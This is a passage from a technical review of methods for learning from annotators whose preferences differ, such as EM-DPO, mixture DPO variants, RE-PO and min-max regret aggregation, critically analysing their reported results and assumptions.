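| EM-DPO | 0.853 / 71.0% | 1.474 / 71.5% | 1.558 / 74.7% | 1.617 / 76.7% |
| Cluster DPO | 0.750 / 70.2% | 1.228 / 71.8% | 1.307 / 74.7% | 1.163 / 76.5% |
| Plain DPO | 0.613 / 68.1% | 1.139 / 73.2% | 1.187 / 75.4% | 1.187 / 75.4% |

EM-DPO's margins are 29% to 39% higher than plain DPO's. Its accuracy is higher for Britain and Pakistan but lower for Indonesia and Mexico, and averages 73.5%, compared with 73.0% for plain DPO. The experiment's settings list 256 evaluation examples. With that many examples, an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of almost three points, so none of these differences in accuracy is convincing by itself.

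There was little accuracy to gain, since even true-label DPO averages 74.0%, one point above plain DPO. The four countries presumably agree on which answer is more popular in most pairs and differ more in how popular it is. If so, separate policies could learn more accurate reward gaps without changing many rankings, which would be a real benefit and would raise the margins.

But a larger margin can also mean that a policy is too confident, because exaggerating the reward gap raises the average margin as long as the policy ranks the more popular answer first. For the Mexican question, the true reward gap is log(84/13), or 1.87, and a policy that learns it has an average margin of 1.37. A policy with a gap of 4 has an average margin of 2.93, although it fits the labels worse and its DPO loss is higher.

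EM-DPO's margins also exceed those of true-label DPO, which is trained with the country labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found further structure within the labelled groups, but in their simulation all users from a country draw their answers independently from the same poll results, so there are no subgroups to find. EM-DPO's policies may instead have received more training over five rounds and become more confident. Comparing DPO losses on the test data would help distinguish an overconfident policy from a better one.

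The table's scoring also favours methods with several policies. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues report the margin of whichever of a method's policies has the highest margin on that country's test data. If four policies were equally good and their measured margins varied independently, the highest would on average be about one standard deviation too high. With two policies the excess would be about half as large, and with plain DPO's single policy there would be none. Cluster DPO used two clusters and EM-DPO four, so the difference between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of EM.

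The test also covers the same questions as the training data. Chidambaram and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten rephrasings of every question, trained on eight of the eleven versions and reserved three for validation and testing. The results therefore show that the policies generalise to new wordings of the training questions, but not that they can predict a country's views on new questions.

### Three personalities and one label per person

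The second experiment tests whether choices among three responses help when each person gives only one label. It uses MPI, a set of 990 phrases that describe behaviour, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Chidambaram and colleagues define three personalities by how much each one values these traits. P1 values openness at 3, extraversion at 2 and neuroticism at −2.5, and is indifferent to the other two. P2 has the same values with the signs reversed. P3 values conscientiousness and agreeableness at 2 each and is indifferent to the rest.

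P1 and P2 each make up 30% of the population and P3 makes up 40%. A person's reward for a phrase is the phrase's score on a trait multiplied by their personality's value for that trait. "Act wild and crazy", which scores +1 on extraversion, has a reward of 2 for P1, −2 for P2 and 0 for P3. Since P1 and P2 are exact opposites and equally common, their preferences cancel in anonymous binary labels, leaving only P3's visible.

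Each simulated person chooses the phrase that suits them best, from either two or three options. The cells again give margin, then accuracy:

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label DPO | 0.977 / 76.0% | 1.226 / 77.3% | 0.696 / 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.152 / 58.4% | 0.423 / 58.4% | 0.729 / 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.116 / 51.5% | 0.134 / 55.0% | 0.585 / 65.1% |
| Cluster DPO, three options | 0.246 / 56.0% | 0.257 / 56.2% | 0.688 / 59.1% |
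| Cluster DPO, two options | 0.222 / 54.4% | 0.223 / 54.7% | 0.546 / 58.4% |
| Plain DPO | 0.031 / 53.2% | 0.020 / 51.2% | 0.228 / 66.6% |

Moving from two options to three raises EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 points for P2, the types whose opposite preferences cancel in binary data, but lowers it by 1.7 points for P3. The margins rise for all three types. The direction of these results agrees with the identification theory, which predicts that a third option should mainly help P1 and P2.

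Excluding true-label DPO, EM-DPO with three options has the best result in most columns, though Chidambaram and colleagues write that it performs best on both margins and accuracy. Cluster DPO with three options has a higher margin for P1, and both plain DPO and EM-DPO with two options are more accurate for P3.

Weighted by the types' shares, accuracy is 58.0% for plain DPO, 58.0% for EM-DPO with two options and 60.4% for EM-DPO with three. True-label DPO reaches 74.4%, so EM with a third option closes about 15% of the gap. Some of the remaining gap is due to true-label DPO's larger dataset, but the policies for P1 and P2 are still much closer to random guessing than to reliably predicting those types' preferences. Five rounds may be too few, as in the ±4 example, where the policies started close together and had barely separated by the fifth round.

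The figures are also noisy. P1 and P2 have opposite preferences and equal shares, so EM-DPO should do about equally well on both, yet its margin with three options is almost three times as large for P2. Plain DPO's accuracies on P1 and P2 should add up to 100% if both types judge similar pairs, because a prediction that is right for one type is wrong for the other, but they add up to 104.4%. An improvement of two or three points for a single type could easily be due to chance.

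Choosing the best of three responses provides two comparisons instead of one, so part of the benefit of a third option may come from extra training information rather than better identification of hidden types. Cluster DPO, which does not infer types from choice probabilities, also gains between 0.7 and 1.6 points of accuracy with three options. EM-DPO gains more than this for P1 and P2, which is some evidence for the identification argument.

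A closer test would give each person two linked binary comparisons instead of one choice among three, since in theory the linked pairs can also identify the types. The experiment supports using three options rather than one isolated pair, but it doesn't show that developers should replace binary labels where they can keep annotator identifiers.

### An outside test without linked labels

Li and colleagues used EM-DPO as a baseline for their own mixture method, which assigns each ranking to a cluster separately, without a record of which rankings came from the same annotator. They trained Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, on two datasets. UltraFeedback ranks four responses by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and they treated each criterion as a hidden type. Persona contains pairwise comparisons from 12 simulated demographic profiles.

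| Method | UltraFeedback: clustering | UltraFeedback: ranking | Persona: clustering | Persona: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 58.2% | – | 57.7% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 59.3% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

Clustering accuracy is the share of rankings assigned to the correct type, using the matching of clusters to types that gives the highest share. EM-DPO's 26.9% on UltraFeedback is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four types. On Persona, its policies ranked responses no better than chance and worse than plain DPO. There were only 1,905 training comparisons for 12 policies, about 160 each.

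If Persona's prompts and responses were independent of the profile, EM-DPO could hardly have done much better. A binary choice has two possible outcomes, and even an ideal classifier can assign only one profile to each, so with 12 equally common profiles its accuracy would be at most 2/12, or 16.7%. EM-DPO's 18.3% is about at that limit. MoPLEx's 57.1% is far above it, so the prompts or responses must differ between profiles, contrary to EM-DPO's assumption.

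EM-DPO's result on UltraFeedback is harder to explain, because a ranking of four responses contains much more information about its type than a single pair does. Li and colleagues attribute MoPLEx's advantage partly to using whole rankings instead of pairs. But when they converted the rankings to pairs and kept the rest of MoPLEx, it still ranked 71.6% of pairs correctly, far above EM-DPO's 59.3%. Even a version with a single policy reached 65.5%. Most of EM-DPO's deficit on this dataset therefore seems to come from something other than the pairwise loss, possibly the extra model-written responses that MoPLEx adds to each ranking or differences in training.

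## Other models of hidden types

EM-DPO gives each annotator a hidden type, so it needs several choices known to come from the same person. Other methods attach a hidden type to each comparison, or model hidden variation in how strongly people feel or how careful they are. These differences determine what data a method needs and which populations it can describe. Mix-DPO, which trains several policies, is a different method from MixDPO, which trains one.

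### A hidden type for each comparison

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, train K policies, which they call experts. They assume that one of K reward functions produced each label, but they don't use information about who gave it. If w_k is the probability of reward function k, then

P(a ≻ b) = Σ_k w_k · P_k(a ≻ b), where P_k(a ≻ b) = σ(r_k(a) − r_k(b)).

A mixture of Bradley-Terry models has the same form as the pooled preferences of annotators with hidden types, so it can fit win rates that no single reward function reproduces.

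The log-likelihood of a label contains the logarithm of this sum, which ties all the experts together. Bohne and colleagues replace it with a variational lower bound. Write P_k for the probability that expert k gives to the observed choice. For any probabilities q_k that add up to one,

log Σ_k w_k · P_k ≥ Σ_k q_k · log(w_k · P_k / q_k),

because the logarithm is concave. The two sides are equal when q_k is the probability that reward function k produced the label, which is EM-DPO's type probability worked out from a single choice.

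Suppose two experts have equal weights and assign the observed choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The log-likelihood is log 0.55, or −0.60. Setting both q's to 0.5 gives a bound of −0.71, while the correct values, 0.73 and 0.27, make the bound equal to the log-likelihood. With the q's fixed, each expert has its own term in the bound, so a developer can train the experts separately. Bohne and colleagues also say that optimising the log-likelihood directly makes the gradients unstable. But the bound and the log-likelihood have the same gradient when the q's are correct, so the main advantage of the bound is that it allows separate training.

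For each small batch of comparisons, the training algorithm computes the q's, updates each expert on those comparisons weighted by q_k, recalculates the experts' rewards from their policies, and updates the weights w_k. In Mix-DPO, the weights are the same for every prompt, and each new weight is the average of q_k over the batch. In MoE-DPO (for "mixture of experts"), a small network called a gate computes the weights from the prompt, and the algorithm trains the gate to predict the q's.

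Mix-DPO infers the type separately for each comparison, so it treats every label as if it came from a different person. Exactly opposite preferences therefore cancel out, as they do in EM-DPO with one binary label per person. Annotator identifiers would not help, because the algorithm does not use them.

The objective for the policies has another problem. Bohne and colleagues combine the experts' rewards into one,

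r(y) = log Σ_k w_k · exp(r_k(y)),

and maximise the expected value of r under the mixture of experts, with a penalty on each expert for departing from its reference policy. The expected reward of a mixture is the weighted sum of its members' expected rewards, so every expert's best policy maximises the same r. Their formula for an expert's target hides this. It starts with r_k and subtracts log(q_k^(r) / w_k), where q_k^(r) is expert k's share of the sum inside the logarithm. But this term equals r_k − r, so the target is r for every expert. If the experts share a reference policy, exact training would make them identical.

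Any specialisation must then come from approximations or incomplete training. A simpler method would drop the combined reward and train each expert on its own weighted DPO loss. This is EM-DPO with every comparison treated as coming from a different annotator.

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They labelled the comparisons by sentiment, informativeness or grammar, and used either three output layers ("heads") on one model or three separate models. The table shows average scores on 10,000 test prompts:

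| | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Head 0 | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Mixture of the three heads | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Mixture of three separate models | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

The heads differ, most clearly in sentiment. But the average q's moved only from one third each to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, so the q's barely identify which criterion produced a label. The mixture also scores lower on informativeness than any of its heads. Choosing one head at random for each review would score about 0.38, slightly above plain DPO, so the mixture's lower score probably comes from how it combines the heads, perhaps by averaging their predictions word by word.

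### People who type the same prompt

A gate whose only input is the prompt can't distinguish between two people who type the same prompt. Suppose two equally common types of user ask for a summary of the same article in the same words, but one type wants it long and the other short. The gate must give both the same weights because its input is identical. Even with perfect experts and correct weights of 0.5 each, every user gets the wrong length half the time.

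If prompts do not depend on type, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume for EM-DPO, the correct weights for every prompt are the types' population shares. The gate then cannot learn anything about annotators' types from the prompts, and MoE-DPO reduces to Mix-DPO. A gate can help when prompts reveal type, for example when specialists and beginners phrase their questions differently. It can also learn differences between topics, but these are not disagreements between annotators, and a single policy can already handle them by responding differently to different prompts.

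The MoE-DPO experiment tests differences between topics. Bohne and colleagues combined prompts for film reviews with prompts for book reviews and described the two tasks as user groups, but scored both by the same measure of positive sentiment. With a gate that kept learning during training, the method scored 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for plain DPO. These results show that specialised heads can help with different tasks, but not that the method can serve people who disagree about the same task.

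Bohne and colleagues also propose giving the gate information about the user, which would remove this limit if the information predicts preferences. The developer would need to record this information for each comparison and have it available when a user asks for a response.

### Preference strength varies, but direction does not

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep a single policy and let the strength of preference vary. In DPO's formula for a choice, β multiplies the difference

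d = log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b)).

MixDPO replaces β with a random positive number s, drawn anew for each comparison, so that

P(a ≻ b) = E_s[σ(s · d)].

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the observed choices. Minimizing it trains the policy and the distribution of s together. In one version, s has a lognormal distribution, and the method approximates the expectation with 16 random draws. In the other, s has a gamma distribution, and the expectation has an exact formula. The lognormal version took 2% longer to train than DPO, and the gamma version took 10% longer.

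When the strength of preferences varies across annotators, win rates grow differently with the difference in quality. Suppose everyone agrees on the ranking, but a one-unit difference in quality is a reward gap of 0.5 for half the annotators and 4 for the other half. A response that is one unit better wins 80% of the time, and one that is two units better wins 87%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model that fits the 80% predicts 94% for the second case, while MixDPO can fit both win rates.

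Even so, ordinary DPO would rank the responses correctly in this population, because a better response has a higher Borda count when everyone shares the same order. If its assumption holds, MixDPO improves on DPO by learning the sizes of the gaps more accurately.

MixDPO cannot represent opposed types. Since s is always positive, s · d has the same sign for everyone, and each person is more likely than not to pick the same response. If half the annotators strongly prefer a and half strongly prefer b, MixDPO can fit the even split only by setting d to zero, which describes a population indifferent between the two. In the 70/30 population, where a wins 51.7% of labels, MixDPO ranks a first, as DPO does. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in strength and not in direction. Allowing negative values of s would only add people who want the exact reverse of the shared ranking,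 and their labels would cancel against the others' as before.

Their tests compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 425 test examples per dataset. Besides PRISM and Anthropic's data they used Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from several cultures. The table shows win rates:

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
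|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Five of the twelve differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains, all with Pythia, and two are losses of 11 and 17 points by the gamma version on Anthropic's data. Imai and colleagues describe the method as preserving aggregate performance. That description fits the lognormal version much better than the gamma version.

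They also propose the variance of s as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset. The variance fell fastest on Anthropic's data, which they regard as the most homogeneous of the three datasets. But the likelihood depends only on the product s · d, so doubling every d and halving every s cuts the variance to a quarter without changing any prediction. The mean of s also fell on Anthropic's data, so part of the drop in variance may be a change of scale. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove the effect of scale, but the resulting measure still could not detect opposed preferences.

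### Clusters of annotators and vectors for individuals

Two papers from 2024 infer each annotator's type from all of that person's labels but assign each annotator to exactly one group. In its clustering step, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) puts each annotator in the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its group's labels, and repeats. EM-DPO avoids this hard assignment by using partial weights, but the difference matters only when people have given few labels.

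Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on annotators simulated by GPT-4, with 30 from each of two groups in the training data. After four rounds, it assigned every annotator to the correct group on all three datasets. They then used the separate rewards to train one policy by a max-min rule. They also trained a single reward model on mixtures of two groups in different proportions. Its accuracy for the second group was 70% when the groups were equally large, 49% when the first was twice as large, and 42% when the first was ten times as large.

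Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use the same kind of clustering but train a policy for each group. Their error bound shows that using more groups fits each person better but leaves less data for estimating each group. They also describe a practical version that uses DPO with expectation-maximization. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) applies Park et al.'s clustering algorithm to a dataset of human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts.

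People may not fall into groups at all. For that case, Park and colleagues give each person i a preference vector θ_i and set

r_i(y) = θ_i · ψ(y),

where ψ is a function, shared by everyone, that turns a response into a short list of k features. The algorithm learns ψ from all the labels together and each θ_i from that person's labels. For a new user, it keeps ψ fixed and fits only a new vector.

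Sharing the features reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With 200 people and 2,880 raw features, as in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, a separate vector for each person requires 576,000 parameters in total. If ten combinations of those features are enough, the shared function and all the personal vectors together require 30,800, and each new user adds only ten.

Each person still has to provide some labels. Park and colleagues prove that, with n labels from a person, the reward lost by that person's policy can shrink no faster than √(k/n) in the worst case, so halving the loss takes about four times as many labels from the same person. Other people's labels help only with the shared features. The upper bound also assumes that preferences are spread fairly evenly over all k directions. If only a few annotators care about something, ψ may represent it poorly, and then no personal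 vector can express it.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one encoder network for everyone instead of a separate fit for each person. The encoder takes a few of a person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a vector that represents their preferences. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input. PAL, a method from 2025, represents each person by an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it. These methods handle continuously varying tastes better than clustering does, but they need some of a user's choices before they can personalise responses.

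### When disagreement counts as error

Another group of models assumes that one response is truly better and that labels for the other are mistakes. In RE-PO, described by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, each annotator has a reliability η, the probability of labelling a pair correctly. Let P be the current policy's probability that the chosen response is the better one. The probability that the label is correct is then

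w = P · η / (P · η + (1 − P) · (1 − η)).

The loss weights the recorded label by w and the reversed label by 1 − w. The algorithm then sets the annotator's reliability to the average w over their labels. It repeats these updates during training.

Consider a population in which 70% of annotators always pick a over b and 30% always pick b. Let every reliability start at 0.9, the value Cao and colleagues use in their main experiments, and let the policy start with no preference. If each round retrains the policy fully on unlimited data, the result is:

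| Round | Weight w of the minority's labels | Policy's probability that a is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 98% |

Ordinary DPO would stop at 70%. In RE-PO, the majority's labels move the policy towards a, which lowers the minority's estimated reliability. That lower estimate then moves the policy further towards a. By the fifth round, RE-PO treats the minority's labels almost entirely as votes for a, although the minority annotators have never contradicted themselves.

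This calculation assumes that the types disagree on every pair. If they disagree on half the pairs, the same thing happens more slowly on that half. If they disagree on only a fifth, the minority's labels on the other pairs keep its estimated reliability high, and the policy settles at 70%, as it does with ordinary DPO. RE-PO therefore poses a greater risk to minorities whose tastes differ widely from the majority's than to those who object to a few kinds of response.

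An annotator who clicks at random should have an estimated reliability of about 0.5, so a value well below that suggests opposite preferences or a misread instruction rather than carelessness. But annotators in a minority that agrees with the majority on half the pairs also end up at 0.5. The repeat test described earlier would distinguish them from annotators who click at random.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreement between annotators to individual taste. When RE-PO estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators, the win rate, adjusted for response length, rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. A language model judged every response by the same standard, so the win rates can't show whether the annotators with low estimated reliability were careless or had different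 preferences.

The reliability interpretation is right when the question has a correct answer or when some people don't try. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who choose between responses from two different models during ordinary use and have little reason to choose carefully. Attentive users should pick the better model's response more often, while users who click at random pick each model's response half the time. An expectation-maximization algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices, and the developer keeps only the labels from attentive users.

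The method relies on knowing how often an attentive user would pick model A. Cai and Li point out that a user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a true preference rate of 60%, or 20% attentive with a true rate of 100%. They mostly assume that the rate is known and the same for everyone. If the assumed rate is 70%, an attentive user who prefers B's style and picks A only 30% of the time gets an attentiveness score of zero, and the filter removes their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users first when their prompts differ, and the same step would help when their tastes differ.

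### What each method needs

| Method | Hidden quantity | Annotator identifiers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | Each annotator's type | Needed, unless annotators choose among three or more responses | One policy per type |
| Mix-DPO | The type behind each comparison | Not used | A mixture of policies with fixed weights |
| MoE-DPO | The type behind each comparison | Not used; the gate could take user information | A mixture of policies with weights that depend on the prompt |
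| MixDPO | The strength of preference in each comparison | Not used | One policy and a distribution of strengths |
| Clustering in MaxMin-RLHF | Each annotator's group | Needed | One reward model per group, then a single policy |
| Clustering by Park and colleagues | Each annotator's group | Needed | One policy per group |
| User vectors | Each person's preference vector | Needed, with some labels from every new user | A reward function for each person |
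| RE-PO | Whether each label is correct, and each annotator's reliability | Needed for separate reliabilities; otherwise everyone shares one | One policy |
| Attentiveness model by Cai and Li | Each user's attentiveness | Needed | A filtered dataset |

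## From several type-specific policies to one deployed model

EM-DPO and the clustering methods leave a developer with several policies, but a user who sends a prompt gets one response. The developer can work out which type the user belongs to and serve that type's policy, or can train a single policy for everyone. Suppose type A makes up 60% of the population and type B 40%, and they value three responses as follows:

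| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (60%) | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Type B (40%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### Serving each user the matching policy

The developer can infer a new user's type by applying EM-DPO's formula for annotators to a few of the user's choices. If a new user picks c over a, a choice type A would make 1.8% of the time and type B 88% of the time, the probability that the user is type A falls from 60% to 3%. The developer can then safely serve type B's policy.

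Picking b over a is weaker evidence and leaves a 36% chance that the user belongs to type A. Although type B is now more likely, the best response is b rather than type B's favourite, c. The expected loss in reward, relative to the user's own favourite, is 1 for b, 1.29 for a and 1.42 for c. When a user's type is uncertain, the best response may be one that neither type's policy favours.

This approach requires the developer to keep every policy available, collect a few comparisons from each user, and have a default policy for users who have given none. It also assumes that users fall into the same types as the annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues did not test this step. For scoring, they chose the best policy for each country in hindsight, which a developer could do only for users whose type is already known.

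Gârbacea argues that language models should adapt to individuals and calls personalisation "a genuine Pareto improvement", because people with minority tastes gain and nobody else loses. That holds if the system identifies people correctly and their preferences affect only themselves. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, as evidence, but this is not a test of policies chosen by inferred type.

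One objection is that personalisation undermines shared standards. If every user gets a different model, auditors cannot easily check how each one behaves, and users may get different versions of the facts. Gârbacea would let style, tone, length and technical level vary, but keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm others the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards. A few type-specific policies would be easier to audit than a model for each person.

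Somebody still has to decide what the common rules are, and people disagree about those too. Safety and ways of refusing requests often caused disagreement in MultiPref. Gârbacea proposes transparent deliberation and decisions that people can contest. That may be a good procedure, but it doesn't specify how to combine the preferences of people who still disagree afterwards.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Gârbacea points to S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters on one graphics processor, and a developer with four types needs only four adapters. Privacy is a harder problem, because patterns of preference can reveal political views, health or sexual orientation. Even a type label can be sensitive if types follow nationality, as they did in the GlobalOpinionQA simulation. A developer could infer a user's type during a conversation and delete it afterwards, but would then have to infer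 it again in the next one.

Detailed knowledge of a user's preferences could also help a model manipulate that user. Gârbacea replies that a uniform model manipulates people too, by pushing them towards majority norms. This does not address the worry that knowing what persuades a particular person gives a model an additional means of influence, though Gârbacea does call for safeguards and user control.

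Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for training one policy for everyone. The developer may be unable to observe types when the model is in use, and a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety may matter more than individual tastes.

### Three rules for a single policy

A single policy needs a rule for trading one type's reward against another's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make this rule more explicit than ordinary training on pooled labels does, although some of this work has appeared only as preprints. With β close to zero, so that the penalty for departing from the reference policy hardly matters, three common rules give three different answers in the example:

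| | a | b | c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | a |
| Reward of the worst-off type | 0 | 1 | 2 | c |
| Largest regret of any type | 2 | 1 | 4 | b |

A type's regret is how much less reward it gets from the deployed policy than from the policy trained for it alone. Response b gives each type a regret of 1. Response a gives type B a regret of 2, and response c gives type A a regret of 4. Letting the policy choose among the responses at random does not change any of the three answers.

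The average depends on each type's share of the population, but the other two rules do not. If type B made up 1% of the population, the worst-off rule would still choose c and the regret rule would still choose b. Leaving out the shares protects small groups, but it makes the result sensitive to which groups the developer recognises. In EM-DPO the number of types is a tuning choice, and adding one small type with extreme preferences could change the policy for everyone.

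MaxMin-RLHF applies the worst-off rule with the usual penalty. It looks for the policy that maximises

min_k E_π[r_k(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues used MaxMin-RLHF to combine preferences for positive sentiment and for brevity, and the trained model's responses were both positive and short. But a single response can satisfy both preferences, so this test shows little about types who want opposite things. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine policies with less computation, points out that MaxMin-RLHF requires several reward models and reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

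### Group-robust training with known groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models. Their method takes comparisons with known group labels and gives the policy the label as an input. According to Brodkey and colleagues, its DPO version minimises the largest DPO loss of any group,

min_π max_k L_k(π),

by giving more weight during training to groups with larger losses. The developer must therefore know the groups before training, whereas EM-DPO infers them.

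A policy can have a large loss on a group's labels and still serve that group well. Suppose one type prefers a to b by a gap of 4 and the other is indifferent. Even the best possible policy has a loss of 0.69 on the indifferent type's labels, because that type chooses between a and b at random with equal probability. The best possible loss on the other type's labels is 0.09. If both types must share one policy, the larger of the two losses is at least 0.69, and the policy reaches that minimum only by learning no preference between a and b. The regret rule would choose a, which gives both types zero regret.

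Giving the policy each user's group label avoids this conflict, because the policy can then respond differently to each type. But Brodkey and colleagues point out that the objective still gives no incentive to reduce a group's loss once it is below the largest one, even if that group could do much better.

### Min-max regret aggregation

Chidambaram and colleagues start from the policies that EM-DPO has learned. Let π_k be the policy for type k. The regret of that type under a shared policy π is

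R_k(π) = E_{π_k}[r_k(y)] − E_π[r_k(y)].

Its reward r_k equals the implicit reward of π_k plus a constant for each prompt. The constant appears in both expectations and cancels, so the developer can calculate regret from the policies without training a reward model. Their method, MinMax Regret Aggregation (MMRA), looks for the policy that minimises

max_k max(R_k(π), 0) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Regret can be negative, because the penalty keeps π_k from maximising reward alone. At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, type A's own policy in the example produces response *a* 72% of the time and has an average reward of 5.68. A policy that always produces *a* has a reward of 6, so type A's regret under it is −0.32, which the objective counts as zero.

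The full algorithm works like a game in which one player adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted regrets and the other raises the weights of the types with the most regret. Each step samples new responses from the current policy and scores them with all K type policies, which takes a lot of memory and computing time.

The lightweight version, MMRA-LW, trains on the existing comparisons instead. It starts with equal weights w_k for the types and gives annotator i's comparisons the weight Σ_k w_k · γ_ik, where γ_ik is the probability, from EM-DPO, that annotator i belongs to type k. After a few batches of weighted DPO, it estimates each type's regret, increases the weights of types with higher regret, and repeats. In the experiments, a run took roughly six hours, with about an hour for the first round of generating and scoring responses and about 15 minutes for each of 20 rounds of training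 and evaluation.

In the numerical example, equal weights would be enough to change which response ranks first. With uniform sampling of responses, DPO ranks a first when the types' weights are 60% and 40%, but b first when both are 50%. In general, though, the lightweight version can produce only policies that DPO would learn from some reweighted population, and the policy with the smallest worst-case regret may not be among them.

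Another variant trains no new policy and instead picks one of the type policies at random for each response, using fixed probabilities that minimise the worst-case regret. Finding these probabilities for K policies means solving a small zero-sum game, which standard algorithms do with provable accuracy. In the example with β near zero, type A's policy always produces a and type B's always produces c. The best mixture uses A's policy two thirds of the time and has a worst-case regret of 1.33. Response b would lower this to 1, but the mixture can't produce b because neither policy does.

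### What the regret results measure

Chidambaram and colleagues compared MMRA-LW with plain DPO and with uniform sampling, which gives all of EM-DPO's policies equal weight. The table shows the regret of each learned type, with negative values set to zero:

| Dataset and method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, MMRA-LW | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
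| GlobalOpinionQA, plain DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, uniform sampling | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| MPI, MMRA-LW | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| MPI, plain DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| MPI, uniform sampling | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

Compared with plain DPO, MMRA-LW lowers the largest regret by 46% on GlobalOpinionQA and 17% on MPI. On MPI it slightly raises type 4's regret, which is acceptable under a rule based only on the worst-served type's regret.

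But the figures measure regret against the policies EM-DPO learned, so any clustering errors carry over. MPI has three simulated personalities, while the table has four learned types, and for two of those personalities even the best-fitting policies predicted choices little better than chance. If EM-DPO failed to separate the types at all and returned four copies of the plain DPO policy, plain DPO would have zero regret for every learned type, however badly it served a minority.

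The scale of the MPI results is also doubtful. The simulated rewards lie between −3 and 3, so no choice of phrase can give anyone a regret above 6, yet uniform sampling has a reported regret of 6.26. The learned policies must be inflating some reward gaps or assigning rewards to text outside the set of phrases. Testing each shared policy against the true simulated rewards would have avoided both problems.

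It is also unclear whether responding to regret caused the improvement. The published update makes each weight proportional to exp(0.01 · R_k), so a type with a regret of 4 gets only 4% more weight than one with no regret. If the update also multiplies by the previous weight, as is standard, a type with a constant regret of 4 would have 2.2 times the weight of one with no regret after 20 rounds. In either case, the weights stay fairly close to equal for much of the training. MMRA-LW also processes 160,000 comparisons, more than three times the size of the GlobalOpinionQA training set, while the settings for EM-DPO specify one pass per round. A run of the same length with fixed equal weights would show how much the regret updates add.

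### Whether comparisons can support a worst-case rule

Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues challenges rules such as max-min on more basic grounds. Let r be the list of all types' rewards for a response, and let f(r) be the score that a rule gives the response. Because comparisons leave the zero point of each type's rewards open, they cannot distinguish r from r + c, where c contains one constant for each type. The optimal policy depends only on differences between scores. If those constants are not to affect it, any two responses must satisfy

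f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = f(r₂) − f(r₁).

Assume that rewards can take any value, and set r₁ to zero. With g(r) = f(r) − f(0), the condition becomes

g(r₂ + c) = g(r₂) + g(c).

The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, so f must be a weighted sum plus a constant, which mathematicians call an affine function. (The published proposition asks only for the same ranking of responses, which is slightly too weak a condition. The cube of the average reward also gives a ranking that the constants cannot change.)

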